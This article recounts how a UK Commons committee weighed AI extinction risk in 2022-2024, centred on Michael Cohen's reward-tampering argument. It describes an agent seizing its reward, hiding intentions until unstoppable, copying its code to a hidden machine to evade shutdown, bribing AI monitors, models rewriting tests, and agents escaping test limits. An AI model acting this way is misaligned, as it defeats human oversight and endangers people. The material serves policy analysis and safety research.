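# How a House of Commons committee weighed the risk of human extinction from AI, 2022 to 2024

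## The committee, its inquiry and the idea of existential risk

Between October 2022 and May 2024, the UK House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee held an inquiry into the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). In its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), the committee named twelve challenges that AI sets for policymakers. The last, "the Existential challenge", concerned the claim that AI is a major threat to human life. In its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the committee concluded that governments should not ignore this risk but that regulators should attend to the here and now.

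On the first morning of public hearings, in January 2023, an Oxford researcher told the committee that a certain kind of AI could kill everyone. Sixteen months later, the members agreed with the Government that the probability of this was low. They gave no numerical estimate, and their reasons for agreeing are hard to find.

### How a select committee works

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs or peers that takes evidence on a subject, reports on it and recommends what ministers should do, but cannot make law. The Commons appointed this one to examine the spending, administration and policy of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and its associated public bodies. The committee is also meant to ensure that policy across government is based on solid scientific evidence. It began the inquiry as the Science and Technology Committee and became the Science, Innovation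 and Technology Committee in 2023, after the government created the new department.

An inquiry starts with a call for evidence, a list of questions that anyone may answer by a deadline. Staff give each submission they publish a reference, such as GAI0046 in this inquiry. The members then question witnesses in public. The transcripts number the questions consecutively across all hearings, so Q28 is the twenty-eighth question of the inquiry. At the end, the chair proposes a draft report, which the members go through paragraph by paragraph in private and may amend or vote on. The formal minutes at the back of the report record who attended and what they decided.

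The committee agreed both AI reports without a vote. On 19 July 2023 eight members, five Conservative and three Labour, agreed all 124 paragraphs of the interim report. On 23 May 2024 five members, all Conservatives, agreed the 211 paragraphs of the final report. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, was absent from the second meeting, and Stephen Metcalfe presided. The verdict on existential risk therefore carries the whole committee's name, although no opposition member attended the meeting that settled it. The minutes do not record whether the absent members agreed with it.

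By convention, the Government must reply to a select committee's report, normally within two months, but it need not do what the committee asks. Computer Weekly's *Parliamentary committee launches inquiry into AI governance* recalled that in March 2022 a House of Lords committee had warned that police forces were using facial recognition and crime-prediction software without properly examining whether they worked. Ministers largely rejected its findings that July, saying that enough checks and balances already existed. In the AI inquiry, the Commons committee waited eleven weeks for an answer to its interim report, from 31 August to 16 November 2023.

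### What the committee set out to ask

The inquiry ran from 20 October 2022 to 28 May 2024, according to UK Parliament's official record, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. As UKAuthority's *Impact of AI on the public sector* noted, the committee announced it a few hours before Liz Truss resigned as leader of the Conservative Party. Nearly all of the work took place under her successor as prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The final report was the committee's last before the 2024 general election.

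The committee set out to examine how AI was affecting different parts of society and the economy, whether and how the state should regulate AI and its uses, and what to make of the Government's proposals for doing so. Its worries were those of 2022, and UK Parliament's page for the inquiry listed biased algorithms, a lack of transparency and decisions that nobody could explain. At the launch, Clark, the Conservative MP for Tunbridge Wells, spoke about machines making more and more of the decisions that affect people's lives. In its call for evidence, parts of which the law firm Burges Salmon reproduced in *MPs' inquiry into artificial intelligence governance in the UK*, the committee asked which body should oversee AI, whether the law was fit for purpose, and what Britain could learn from other countries. Human extinction was not on the committee's list of concerns until witnesses raised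 it.

Eleven MPs sat on the committee when the inquiry ended: six Conservatives, four Labour members and one from the Scottish National Party. The committee published more than 100 written submissions and heard 33 witnesses over nine days, asking 822 numbered questions. Twenty-four witnesses gave evidence before the interim report came out. The other nine, who appeared in the autumn and winter of 2023, were regulators, ministers, officials and an adviser to the Prime Minister. Members also travelled to Boston, Washington and Brussels. The hearings also covered drug discovery, school examinations, the rights of musicians and actors, and police use of facial recognition, so existential risk took up only a small share of the committee's time.

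### Existential and catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some equally permanent loss of humanity's future. *Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay on the OECD's website for AI policy, gives the standard definition, which covers events that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half includes outcomes that people survive, such as permanently losing all say over their future. The committee used the term mainly for extinction.

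A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm that humanity would survive, such as an accident or attack that kills thousands. It differs from an existential risk partly in size, but the difference also affects what a government can usefully do.

An asteroid a few tens of metres across, for example, could flatten a city. The sensible policies are warning, evacuation and relief, which the survivors can improve before the next one. An asteroid ten kilometres across might leave nobody to run the relief effort, so the only policy worth having is to find it years ahead and push it off course. Governments do pay for that work. NASA has been spending about $150 million a year on finding and tracking large asteroids, according to *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. NASA has also tested deflection by crashing a spacecraft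 into an asteroid.

AI policy divides in a similar way between disasters that people survive and extinction. If a faulty or misused system killed several thousand people, investigators could establish the cause, courts could award damages, and Parliament could tighten the rules before the next system came into use. Much ordinary regulation develops this way, in response to accidents. This approach cannot work for an accident with no survivors, so a government that takes that possibility seriously has to act before there are any victims. A regulator is then in the uncomfortable position of having to justify costs to industry with an argument about the future.

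People often confuse existential risk with catastrophic risk. In 2023 Ian Hogarth, an investor whom the Government appointed that year to lead its taskforce on advanced AI models, wrote of a "God-like AI" that could destroy the human race. Matt Clifford, who advised the Government on AI, said that models expected within two years could "kill many humans, not all humans". The committee's interim report quoted both men in the same paragraph, although Hogarth was describing an existential risk and Clifford a catastrophic one.

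Two further terms describe how an existential risk might come about. Superhuman AI is AI that does nearly every task better than people, as defined by Michael Cohen, the Oxford researcher at the first hearing (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Asked about "transformative AI", he said he was more comfortable defining superhuman AI, because it is easier to say whether a machine completes a task than whether it is intelligent. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. At the same hearing, Metcalfe asked whether people could not simply pull the plug. Cohen agreed that they could today, but he worried about a system clever enough to hide its intentions until they no longer could.

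These ideas are distinct, and some of the disagreement in the inquiry comes from treating them as one. A person may expect superhuman AI and also expect people to keep control of it. Loss of control might be brief, or confined to one system, and do little damage. A terrorist who used an ordinary chatbot to help make a poison would create a catastrophic risk without any loss of control, because the software would be doing what its user wanted.

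### The spring of 2023

The deadline for written evidence was 25 November 2022. Five days later the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on request, and AI became a subject of interest beyond specialists. When the committee held its first hearing in January, Clark opened by reading out three questions that ChatGPT had composed for an inquiry into AI. They were so similar to the committee's own questions that the clerks suspected ChatGPT had had access to the terms of reference.

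In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangerous technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest AI experiments. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* quotes the letter's central question, whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The same month, the Government set out its own policy in a White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023). Ministers proposed five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, which existing regulators would apply in their own fields. They planned no new law at first. They thought it premature to introduce specific regulation for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, because it might stifle innovation.

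Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, told the committee that its inquiry had been "a valuable resource" for the White Paper. By then the committee had been taking oral evidence for nine weeks, and human extinction had come up on the first day.

The White Paper mentions existential risk in part of one sentence, in a box about assessing risk on page 50. In that box, ministers explained why they wanted a central team to watch for dangers that fall between regulators. The team would monitor future risks, including "high impact but low probability" ones such as the existential risks that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the full range of human abilities) might pose and the dangers of AI for biosecurity. The department gave no estimate of the probability beside the phrase, and no argument or source for calling it low.

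The phrase is hard to read as the result of an assessment. It stands in quotation marks in the White Paper itself and introduces examples, which suggests that officials had put two AI dangers into a familiar category from risk management. One of the two, biosecurity, could easily be catastrophic without being existential. The passage was meant to justify a team that would assess such risks later. A few pages later, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology conceded that researchers did not agree on how foundation models work, what risks they pose or how much they can do. That is a fair summary of the science in 2023, but it gives little support to a confident rating of "low". The committee nevertheless quoted the phrase in both its reports, and in the second it called it the Government's "initial assessment" and judged it apparently accurate.

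Even if the probability is low, it matters how low. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) set out the rule that safety engineers follow: the worse a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thought that well-qualified commentators on AI were neglecting this rule. The usual way to make it exact is to multiply the probability of an event by the harm it would do. If AI has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 8,000 lives. At one chance in a hundred, it is 80 million. Many people would call both chances low, and the White Paper's phrase fits either, but the second would justify spending ten thousand times as much on prevention.

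The probability in such sums is a judgement, because there are no past extinctions by AI from which to work out a frequency, and a small change in that judgement alters the answer enormously. A sceptic can reasonably refuse to base policy on an invented number. But the same objection applies to an unexplained "low", and it does not refute Price's rule. A government that proposes to set aside a risk as improbable still needs some reason to think it improbable enough.

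On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research charity, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, as did scholars from other fields and executives of AI companies. Some critics thought it was an industry ploy to advertise products or shape regulation. Brauner and Chan (2023), two researchers who had signed, replied in *Time* that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. A group of other specialists, with decades of experience in the field, complained in The Conversation's *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks rather than speculating about its potential* that speculative fears had come to dominate public thinking about AI.

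The statement is good evidence that worry about extinction had spread well beyond a fringe. It provides little evidence about the size of the risk, because the signatories gave no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. It also does not contradict the White Paper. Someone who thinks nuclear war unlikely in any given year can still want governments to make preventing it a priority, and could take the same view of AI.

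The committee had little opportunity to question witnesses about any of this before it reported. Its last hearing of the summer was on 24 May, six days before the statement appeared, and its next was on 25 October. The members agreed their interim report between those two hearings and included the statement in a footnote.

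## Two Oxford researchers warn MPs of extinction, January 2023

The committee's first witnesses, on 25 January 2023, were Michael Osborne, professor of machine learning at Oxford, and Michael Cohen, a doctoral student working with him. Osborne, who had co-founded the AI company Mind Foundry, spoke by video from the Far East. They had submitted joint written evidence, GAI0046 and GAI0116. Clark asked about its passages on the economic value of different types of AI. Aaron Bell, a Conservative, turned to what he called the "slightly bleaker part", on catastrophic and existential risk.

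The MPs asked them 54 questions, and nobody mentioned extinction until about halfway through. Until then the discussion covered definitions, biased data, parole decisions, policing and jobs. At question 28 Tracey Crouch, another Conservative, asked Cohen to expand on the risks AI poses to its users and to people who encounter it in everyday life. According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's transcript, he replied that superhuman AI brought a risk "of a different sort of class", which was that "it could kill everyone".

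### Dogs, bears and rewards

Cohen explained the risk by comparing AI systems to animals trained with treats. A dog that gets a treat for sitting learns to sit. Developers train many AI systems in much the same way, through a method called reinforcement learning, which uses a number called a reward instead of food. This works as long as the trainer controls the supply. A dog that finds the treat cupboard can help itself and ignore the trainer. If someone took a bag of treats into the woods and tried to give them to a bear only for good behaviour, the bear would probably take the bag.

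On this account, an AI system behaves well because it is too weak to do otherwise. While it cannot control its reward, it has to earn it by doing what people like. Once it can gain enough power to control its own feedback, the same algorithm leads it to do that instead. Its makers would see a useful system while it was weak and quite different behaviour later, even if the software worked as designed and they had not given it a bad goal.

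In Cohen's account, a system that stole its reward would cause human extinction by trying to keep it. He imagined something much smarter than people and "monomaniacally" set on its reward. It would take over the world to secure the reward and then put as much energy as it could into protecting it, which "would leave us without any energy for ourselves". He and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had explained this for general readers in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. Asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" might all interrupt the reward, and more energy would always give a little more protection against them. People would therefore both threaten the system and compete with it for all the energy on Earth.

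Cohen put figures on this in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A system that could raise its probability of maximum reward over the next million years from 99.9999% to 99.99999% would do so. If the maximum is one point a year, the improvement is worth 0.9 of a point on average. That is a small gain from conquering the planet, but the system's reward does not account for the energy it uses or the people who starve. Over five years, the same improvement is worth less than a hundred-thousandth of a point, and almost any drawback or danger in seizing power would outweigh it. The argument therefore depends heavily on how far ahead the system plans.

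### The six assumptions

Cohen's answer summarised a paper from five months earlier, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022). The paper analysed an idealised agent, meaning a program that observes the world and chooses actions to pursue a goal. It was a theoretical paper about future systems, and its conclusions hold only if its assumptions are true.

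The paper opens with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. People point a camera at the box and reward an agent according to the number the camera records, hoping the agent will learn to improve the world. But the number on the box and the number in the camera have always been the same, so the agent's past rewards fit either one equally well. To find out which number determines its reward, the agent could put a sheet with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward would match the number on the sheet. From then on, the agent would work to control what the camera records, and the state of the world would matter only as a means to that.

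Cohen went through the paper's six assumptions in the interview:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information, so it will run a cheap test to find out which hypothesis is right.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the explanation its designers intended, the box rather than the camera.
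4. Such tests cost it little.
5. It has a wide enough choice of actions that some plan would give it lasting control of its reward, and it is capable enough to find that plan.
6. It would beat weaker opponents, humanity included, in any contest that it is possible to win.

Cohen did not think these assumptions were certain. He had designed an agent that violates the second, though he expected ordinary progress in the field to produce agents that satisfy it. The third fails for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler idea than a theory about a computer on Earth that scores games. The fourth fails for an agent that maximizes only its next few rewards, because a test would use up too much of that short period.

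An obvious remedy is to teach the agent that what the camera sees is not the goal. The trainers could hold paper in front of the lens themselves and press a button that means "this one does not count". Cohen replied that the agent could then suppose that reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button, which fits the new evidence just as well. He accepted that enough tricks like this might make the unwanted explanation so complicated that the agent would never consider it, and he wanted other people to look into that.

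The first four assumptions are enough to give an agent a reason to tamper. Extinction also requires the last two, which are claims about power that the magic box example does not address. When the interviewer remarked that large groups of people had tried to take over the world and failed, Cohen agreed that it was hard, but he argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would succeed. A reader could accept the reasoning about the box and the camera and still doubt that claim.

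The paper also discusses five possible ways to avoid the problem and the biggest concerns about each. They include agents that look only a short way ahead, agents that avoid risk, and agents that infer what people want by watching them. Hutter had earlier been more hopeful about design. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) proposed principles for building agents that would have no reason to interfere with their rewards. The two papers are compatible, because an agent built on such principles would be an exception to the later argument, but they leave open how much special effort safety would take.

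### Whether an AI system wants its reward

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, published an objection titled "Reward is not the optimization target". Cohen's interviewer explained it with dogs again. In this example, the trainer gives no treats. She watches ten puppies from a litter, breeds from the one that does best, and repeats this for generations. She ends up with dogs that are good at the task, but none of them has ever received anything for it or has any notion of being in a contest. If reinforcement learning is more like breeding dogs than giving them treats, the reward shapes the system from outside, and the system has no reason to seek it.

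Cohen answered with the example of a program that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it must work out what counts as success in each new game, and it can learn that only from something it observes, such as the score on the screen. Whether or not that observation is called a reward, the program treats it as evidence about its goal and can interfere with it. Cohen also asked how a system could collect far more reward than any person without trying to. He granted that a narrowly trained system might simply pursue its task, but he considered that a case in which his third assumption fails.

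This narrows the disagreement a good deal. Turner's objection is strongest for a system that acquires its habits in training and then runs unchanged. ChatGPT in early 2023 was fairly close to that, and Cohen pointed out that its users could not enter rewards as they went along. Cohen's argument is strongest for a system that must keep discovering new goals while it works, which he thought many valuable jobs would require. Researchers would have to examine real systems to learn which description fits them, and no superhuman system existed.

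### What Cohen wanted to regulate

Crouch had asked how to mitigate the risk and took Cohen's first answer to mean that nobody could. She said "Thank goodness" when he told her that it could be mitigated.

His argument did not apply to every kind of AI. A system that only predicts things has no plan, so he did not expect it to take over anything. A system that imitates a person would be no more likely to seize the world than the person it imitates. He thought these safer kinds could be enormously valuable. Very good imitations of people could do much of the work people now do, far more cheaply, and the economy might grow "unfathomably".

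He therefore told the committee that AI was "the wrong concept" for a regulator. Crouch had worried that no one could write rules for something no one could define. Cohen proposed leaving the term out and writing rules for "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world". This definition excludes translation programs, which do not plan, and systems that look only one step ahead. It also excludes chess engines, which plan but do not have to learn how their world works because their programmers give them the rules.

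Crouch then asked how anyone could regulate a black box, a system whose workings even its makers cannot read. Cohen expected little from attempts to inspect such a system's thinking. He would regulate the design of the algorithm that produces it, which people write and can read. Crouch asked whether the regulator might itself be an AI. Cohen supposed it could have help from AI, "but I think humans could manage". In the interview he was more doubtful about using AI systems as guards. He argued that a guard trained by reward would also take control of its reward if it could, so a cleverer system would only need to offer it maximum reward for ever in return for keeping quiet.

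The proposal has the advantage of leaving most of the industry alone, but products do not divide neatly into Cohen's two categories. He himself described ChatGPT as a text predictor that its developers had also trained to maximise a reward, so it fits both. "Long-term" is also a matter of degree, and he gave the MPs no threshold. His proposal would forbid much of what a company would want from an AI system that ran a project for a year.

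### Osborne on the dodo, arms races and nuclear weapons

Osborne agreed with everything Cohen had said about AI systems whose workings nobody can read, and when Bell asked him about the "bleak scenario", he called it realistic. He argued more from history than from algorithms. He said AI is an attempt to bottle whatever has let humans change the face of the earth, and if the attempt succeeds, the result will threaten us as we threatened other species, "such as the dodo". The comparison usefully shows that one species can wipe out another without hating it. It does not explain why software would pursue what people need, and the two men's case relies on the reward argument for that.

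Earlier in the session, Osborne had given Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, a small-scale example of that argument while explaining why clean data would not remove every bias. He described a dog in Paris in 1908 that rescued a child from the Seine and received a piece of steak. It was rewarded again for a second rescue, and soon it was rescuing children every other day. An investigation found that the dog was pushing them in. Osborne said an AI system likewise meets "the goals that we say, not the goals that we want".

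Osborne was most alarmed by the current competition in AI. He described an arms race between the United States and China and another among technology firms. Google had just called back its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and said publicly that it would recalibrate the risk it accepted in releasing AI tools, because of pressure from OpenAI. When Clark asked whether "arms race" was a metaphor, Osborne said it was literal, since AI is a military technology and the country that masters it first may gain an enormous advantage. He wanted governments to adopt the precautionary principle and play for time.

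Osborne drew some hope from the fact that governments had regulated the use of nuclear weapons fairly well for several decades. If they came to see advanced AI as comparably dangerous, he said, "perhaps we could arrive at similar frameworks". The Independent's *'Superhuman AI' could cause human extinction, MPs told* reported this as advice to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. Osborne had been more tentative, and Cohen had argued that most AI did not need such regulation.

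Osborne also thought that the AI of January 2023 was "very far from human-level intelligence". He said ChatGPT could not give a sensible answer when asked how to join two sheets of paper with only scissors and a sticking plaster, although almost any child would see that the plaster could hold them together. He reminded the committee that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had forecast in 2016 that radiologists would be out of work within six years, yet they were still working seven years later. But his warning was about systems that did not yet exist. He saw every reason to expect AI at least as capable as people "even this century", though not immediately.

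### How soon

Bell asked both men where AI would be in five, ten and twenty years. Osborne had already called prediction "a mug's game". He was confident that over the next five years or so AI would take over routine work faster than jobs built on leadership, negotiation or persuasion, but beyond that his predictions became "much murkier". He noted that forecasters had been wrong in both directions. For about seven years Elon Musk had been promising self-driving cars within a year, while programs that write text had improved much faster than people expected.

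Cohen was confident that nothing he had described would happen in the next week or month, and he thought it was "several years at least" away. He saw a small chance of it within five years, by January 2028, and a chance that it would not come for another sixty. He did not expect much notice, because progress often comes in bursts, and he thought the world might look quite normal a few months beforehand. He gave the example of Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of nuclear energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction.

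Cohen estimated that superhuman AI might arrive in five to sixty years, a range wide enough to be hard to refute. He concluded that governments should prepare for the early end of that range, because if such AI came soon and they had done nothing, "we are out of luck". Both witnesses said there was a realistic danger that it would then kill everyone, but no member asked either of them for a probability. The committee therefore had no figure from them when it later had to judge whether the risk was low.

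### The MPs' objections

Stephen Metcalfe, the Conservative who would preside over the final report, was the most sceptical. He had started a parliamentary group on AI in 2016 because he feared that machines would replace his constituents, but he had not seen this happen. He asked Cohen for a case of AI replacing people and not just helping them. Cohen had none, and the closest comparison he could offer was the horse after the combustion engine arrived. Metcalfe said people were "a bit more flexible" than horses. Cohen agreed and said this was why AI had not yet displaced people. He did not expect it to encroach gradually.

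Metcalfe's suggestion of pulling the plug produced the sharpest exchange. Cohen, who worried that a system might hide its intentions, said that in its place he would first get on to the internet and copy his code to a machine that no one knew about. Metcalfe did not want to go far down "that rabbit hole", because he thought the scenario unrealistic. He did not explain why and moved on to repeatability, the idea that people could check a system they do not understand by seeing whether it keeps giving the results they want. Cohen thought this sensible in some settings but doubted that a series of tests would reveal much about whether a system might do something truly catastrophic.

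Each man had a point that the other did not address. Metcalfe did not respond to Cohen's argument about the mechanism. Cohen assumed a system "much smarter than us across every domain", which would win almost by definition. A system that was brilliant at programming but poor at judging what people will notice might well give itself away while people could still switch it off.

Bell asked whether this was the same sort of scare as the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory, might accidentally end the universe. Cohen replied that the two seemed similar at first glance, but that academics had then looked more closely. They had found nothing to worry about at CERN, while with AI, the closer they looked, the more the concern held up. This fairly described his own research but overstated agreement in the field, where many people had looked and disagreed. Physicists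 also had a check that AI researchers lack, because cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years at higher energies than any accelerator produces without destroying it.

Bell asked whether the complexity of nature might limit AI. Cohen said AI could not beat the uncertainty principle, the rule in physics that no one can know both a particle's position and its speed exactly, but he saw no other limit. He said people had once denied that heavier-than-air flight was possible "while birds were flying around them", and that human beings were likewise proof that intelligence was possible.

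Bell asked how rules could be enforced, since they would surely have to be global and nothing would oblige anyone to keep them. Cohen asked him to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that killed everyone when pressed. If every country understood that, Cohen said, there would be no race to Mars. The committee included the image in its interim report.

The button argument works only if everyone is nearly certain what the button does. A government that put the chance of disaster at one in a hundred, and expected a rival to press first, might well press the button. Real AI systems are also more tempting than the button, because they would earn money and win battles for some time before anything went wrong. Cohen said agreement depended on "a shared understanding of the risks", and the exchanges with Metcalfe suggested that the people in the committee room did not yet have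 one.

Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative with a background in biology, said that living things keep one another in check by competing for food and air. She suggested that regulators might make AI systems aware that they depend on electricity and maintenance, and therefore on people. Cohen said that an advanced system would start to worry about its power supply without being told to, once it realised that an electrical failure could stop it from achieving its goals. He was less confident that anyone could write the rule she wanted. By his own argument, this worry would make the system more dangerous, because the system would then have a reason to take over the power station.

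### Evidence from real systems

Later that morning Manish Patel, who runs a healthcare AI company called Jiva.ai, described a program that had been getting excellent results at finding breast cancer in scans. Its developers found that it was ignoring the tumours and reading the diagnosis, which was printed in one corner of the image. Like the dog in Paris, the program had scored well on the chosen measure in a way its makers had not imagined, without any plan or ill intent.

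Cheating of this kind by more recent models would support part of Cohen's argument. If developers reward a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, and the model rewrites the tests, it has tampered with the source of the reward instead of writing code that works, much as an agent might deceive the camera and ignore the box. But rewriting a test file requires no long-term plan or power over people, so it provides little evidence about the fifth and sixth assumptions, on which the argument for extinction depends.

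Escapes are more relevant to Metcalfe's point about the plug. In September 2026 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, to ask about several OpenAI agents that had escaped the limits of a test that July (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The escapes make the "rabbit hole" harder to dismiss than it was in 2023, although an escape that people notice and report falls well short of the hidden copy that Cohen described.

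Cohen did not expect a gradual build-up of such incidents to resolve the question. In the interview he doubted that a moderately advanced agent would attempt a smaller version of the takeover, because people would shut it down for doing anything that looked bad. A capable planner would behave well until it could win. If he is right, good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of safety, and his theory is hard to check by watching what AI systems do. This is also why he wanted to regulate their design. Hadfield, Cohen and colleagues (2024), including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, urged governments to prepare for AI systems that nobody can safely test. Their paper appeared in the journal *Science* a month before the committee finished its work.

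## What the other witnesses said, February to May 2023

On 22 February 2023, four weeks after Cohen and Osborne gave evidence, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee put the two Oxford researchers' warning to witnesses from three companies: Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible innovation team; Hugh Milward, who ran corporate, external and legal affairs for Microsoft in the UK; and Adrian Joseph, chief data and AI officer at BT. Aaron Bell chaired the session because Greg Clark was steering a bill on sexual harassment through another committee. Neither researcher was a witness that day.

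### The question to industry

Stephen Metcalfe, who in January had called a hidden takeover unrealistic, asked whether people should worry about where AI was leading. Milward was not worried, because Microsoft thought of AI as a co-pilot, not an autopilot. Gennai was excited, though she said she was "hired to be the one who worries". Joseph was "uncomfortably excited".

Metcalfe complained that all these answers stayed "within a visible horizon". He wanted to know what to do now so that nobody would regret the outcome in 50 years. Joseph had spoken of keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person supervises the system. Metcalfe said an AI "might decide that, actually, we are the problem" and remove people from the loop because they got in the way of its task.

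All three replied by describing methods, and none told Metcalfe whether an AI might do what he had described. Gennai said Google consulted civil rights groups and futurists and ran exercises to imagine possible outcomes. Joseph favoured regulation sector by sector, with more international co-operation. Milward recommended the example of Mary Warnock, the philosopher who led an inquiry into human embryology in the 1980s, because her principles had outlasted the science of her day.

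Warnock's committee is an awkward example for Milward, who wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The committee is best known for a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory, which later became law. The limit applies whatever the research is for, so it is closer to Cohen's proposal to restrict certain designs of AI.

Katherine Fletcher compared ordinary AI systems to cars, some as simple as a Model T Ford and some as complex as a Bugatti Veyron. She contrasted these with "long-term planning algorithms" that would be smarter than people. Given a mission, such a system might decide that the best way to achieve it was to remove all cows, or all humans, from the planet. She later gave a fuller example, in which someone asks a very clever system to cure climate change and it works out that cows are a major cause. By then it controls the cattle-feed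 manufacturers through the internet. The cows disappear, and nobody knows why, because nobody can read how the system reached its decision.

Milward said he might not be the best person to answer. He did not know what a long-term planning algorithm was, and he could not think who would be developing one in a company like Microsoft. This was partly because of the wording, since Fletcher had shortened a definition that Cohen had drawn up for regulators, and no company sold a product under that name. Bell had also told the room that Milward's background was in politics and reputation management. Joseph was not aware of BT building such systems either. Both answers are evidence of what two executives thought their companies were making in early 2023, but they have little bearing on what someone might make later.

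### Gennai's argument and the dog in the Seine

Gennai was the only one of the three to give a reason for doubting the danger. "AI does not learn by itself where it is going," she told Fletcher. She said that people write the objective function (the score a system learns to maximise), choose the data and monitor the results, so she would "maybe not share the same concern" that AI could get out of control.

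Osborne's dog illustrates that choosing a system's objective does not by itself give people control over how the system meets it. People had set the dog's objective by giving it steak for each rescue, and it met that objective by pushing children into the Seine to rescue them.

Monitoring is a better safeguard. The Parisians noticed there were too many rescues, looked into it and could stop handing out steak. Google and Microsoft monitored their products in much the same way. Gennai's staff tried to break each product before its release and afterwards learned from the faults users found. Milward recalled a journalist whose long conversation with Microsoft's new chat service had taken a worrying turn. The company made changes very quickly, and he said it could not have learned what was wrong without letting people use the service.

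That is a sensible way to deal with mistakes that people survive, but it would do little against the system Cohen feared, which would behave well as long as people could still stop it. Gennai's evidence also showed how hard it is to make even a closely watched system behave as intended. She told Dawn Butler that generative AI sometimes "hallucinates", giving false answers to harmless questions. Hundreds of Google researchers were working on this, and she called it "an unsettled question".

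Fletcher's version of the warning was also easier to answer than Cohen's original. In hers, someone gives a machine a careless goal, which a company can answer by promising to choose goals carefully. Cohen had argued that a capable system might seize control of its own reward whatever goal its makers intended, but no MP put that argument to Gennai.

When Fletcher objected that nobody would see the decision about the cows being made, Joseph suggested a human in the loop, continual checks, and other AI models to test whether the results were right. She asked whether a person could monitor what a system does without understanding how it works. He thought so, and remarked that "the ultimate black box is our brain". He had a point, since employers judge their staff by what they do and cannot read their minds. But staff are not far cleverer than their employers. Metcalfe had also asked what would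 happen if the system got rid of the person doing the checking.

### "Low likelihood but high risk"

Milward told Fletcher that Parliament should "solve for the most common issues" while keeping an eye on the most extreme. Fletcher described the extreme issues as "low likelihood but high risk," and Milward agreed.

Five weeks later the Government's White Paper classed existential risks from AI as "high impact but low probability". There is no evidence that officials took the idea from this exchange. But Fletcher supplied the words, and the witness agreed with them just after telling her that he did not know what the technology was, which shows how easily such a rating can get into the record without anyone working it out.

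In the same answer Milward changed his position on regulation. He had told the committee several times to regulate the use of AI and not AI itself. His example was facial recognition, which can be used to find a missing child or to help a regime round up its citizens, so he thought the law should look at what the customer does with it. For the extreme case, he said the principles should also cover the algorithm's design and how it operates. This was a considerable concession, because if the danger comes from what a system does of its own accord, banning particular uses will not prevent it, and a regulator has to look at the design. Cohen had argued the same in January. No member pointed this out, and Fletcher moved on to Gennai.

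### What Hall and Shadbolt stressed instead

Two computer scientists gave evidence after the companies. Dame Wendy Hall of Southampton had co-written a review of AI for the Government in 2017, and Sir Nigel Shadbolt of Oxford had worked on AI since the late 1970s. Bell asked them whether big technology firms were taking the risks seriously enough. Shadbolt found it encouraging that the firms were alert to the issues.

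Hall talked mainly about dependence on other countries. She wanted Britain to develop its own large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Otherwise the NHS and the intelligence services might have to rely on foreign technology for some of their most sensitive work. She warned that China was building such models too, and said Britain had to "keep our foot on the accelerator". Osborne had cited the same rivalry with China as a reason to delay.

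Hall's main safety proposal was auditing. Hall said research on AI that can explain itself would take years, so in the meantime people should test unexplainable systems and simulate how they behave in different settings. Citizens' groups should also have an easy way to report faults. Shadbolt was more hopeful about explainable AI and said that accepting that black boxes must stay closed was "a counsel of despair". He pointed to civil aviation, where software goes through extraordinary testing, though he did not think every AI system needed as much. These are good remedies for a faulty medical program, but Cohen had doubted that tests would expose a system planning something catastrophic, and nobody asked Hall or Shadbolt about that.

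Shadbolt came nearest to the January warning when he recalled that Fletcher had asked about "self-serving systems". He gave the example of malicious software that uses machine learning and copies itself from computer to computer. That danger already existed in 2023 and does not require superhuman intelligence.

### Rules built in from the start

Fletcher raised her own remedy with almost everyone she questioned. In January she had asked Cohen about making AI systems aware of what they depend on, and he had doubted that anyone could write such a rule. Later the same morning, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee heard a different view from Manish Patel of Jiva.ai. Fletcher asked him whether the industry would need to build in a way for people to intervene. "Inherently, you probably will at some point," he said, and she replied that there was no time to explore it.

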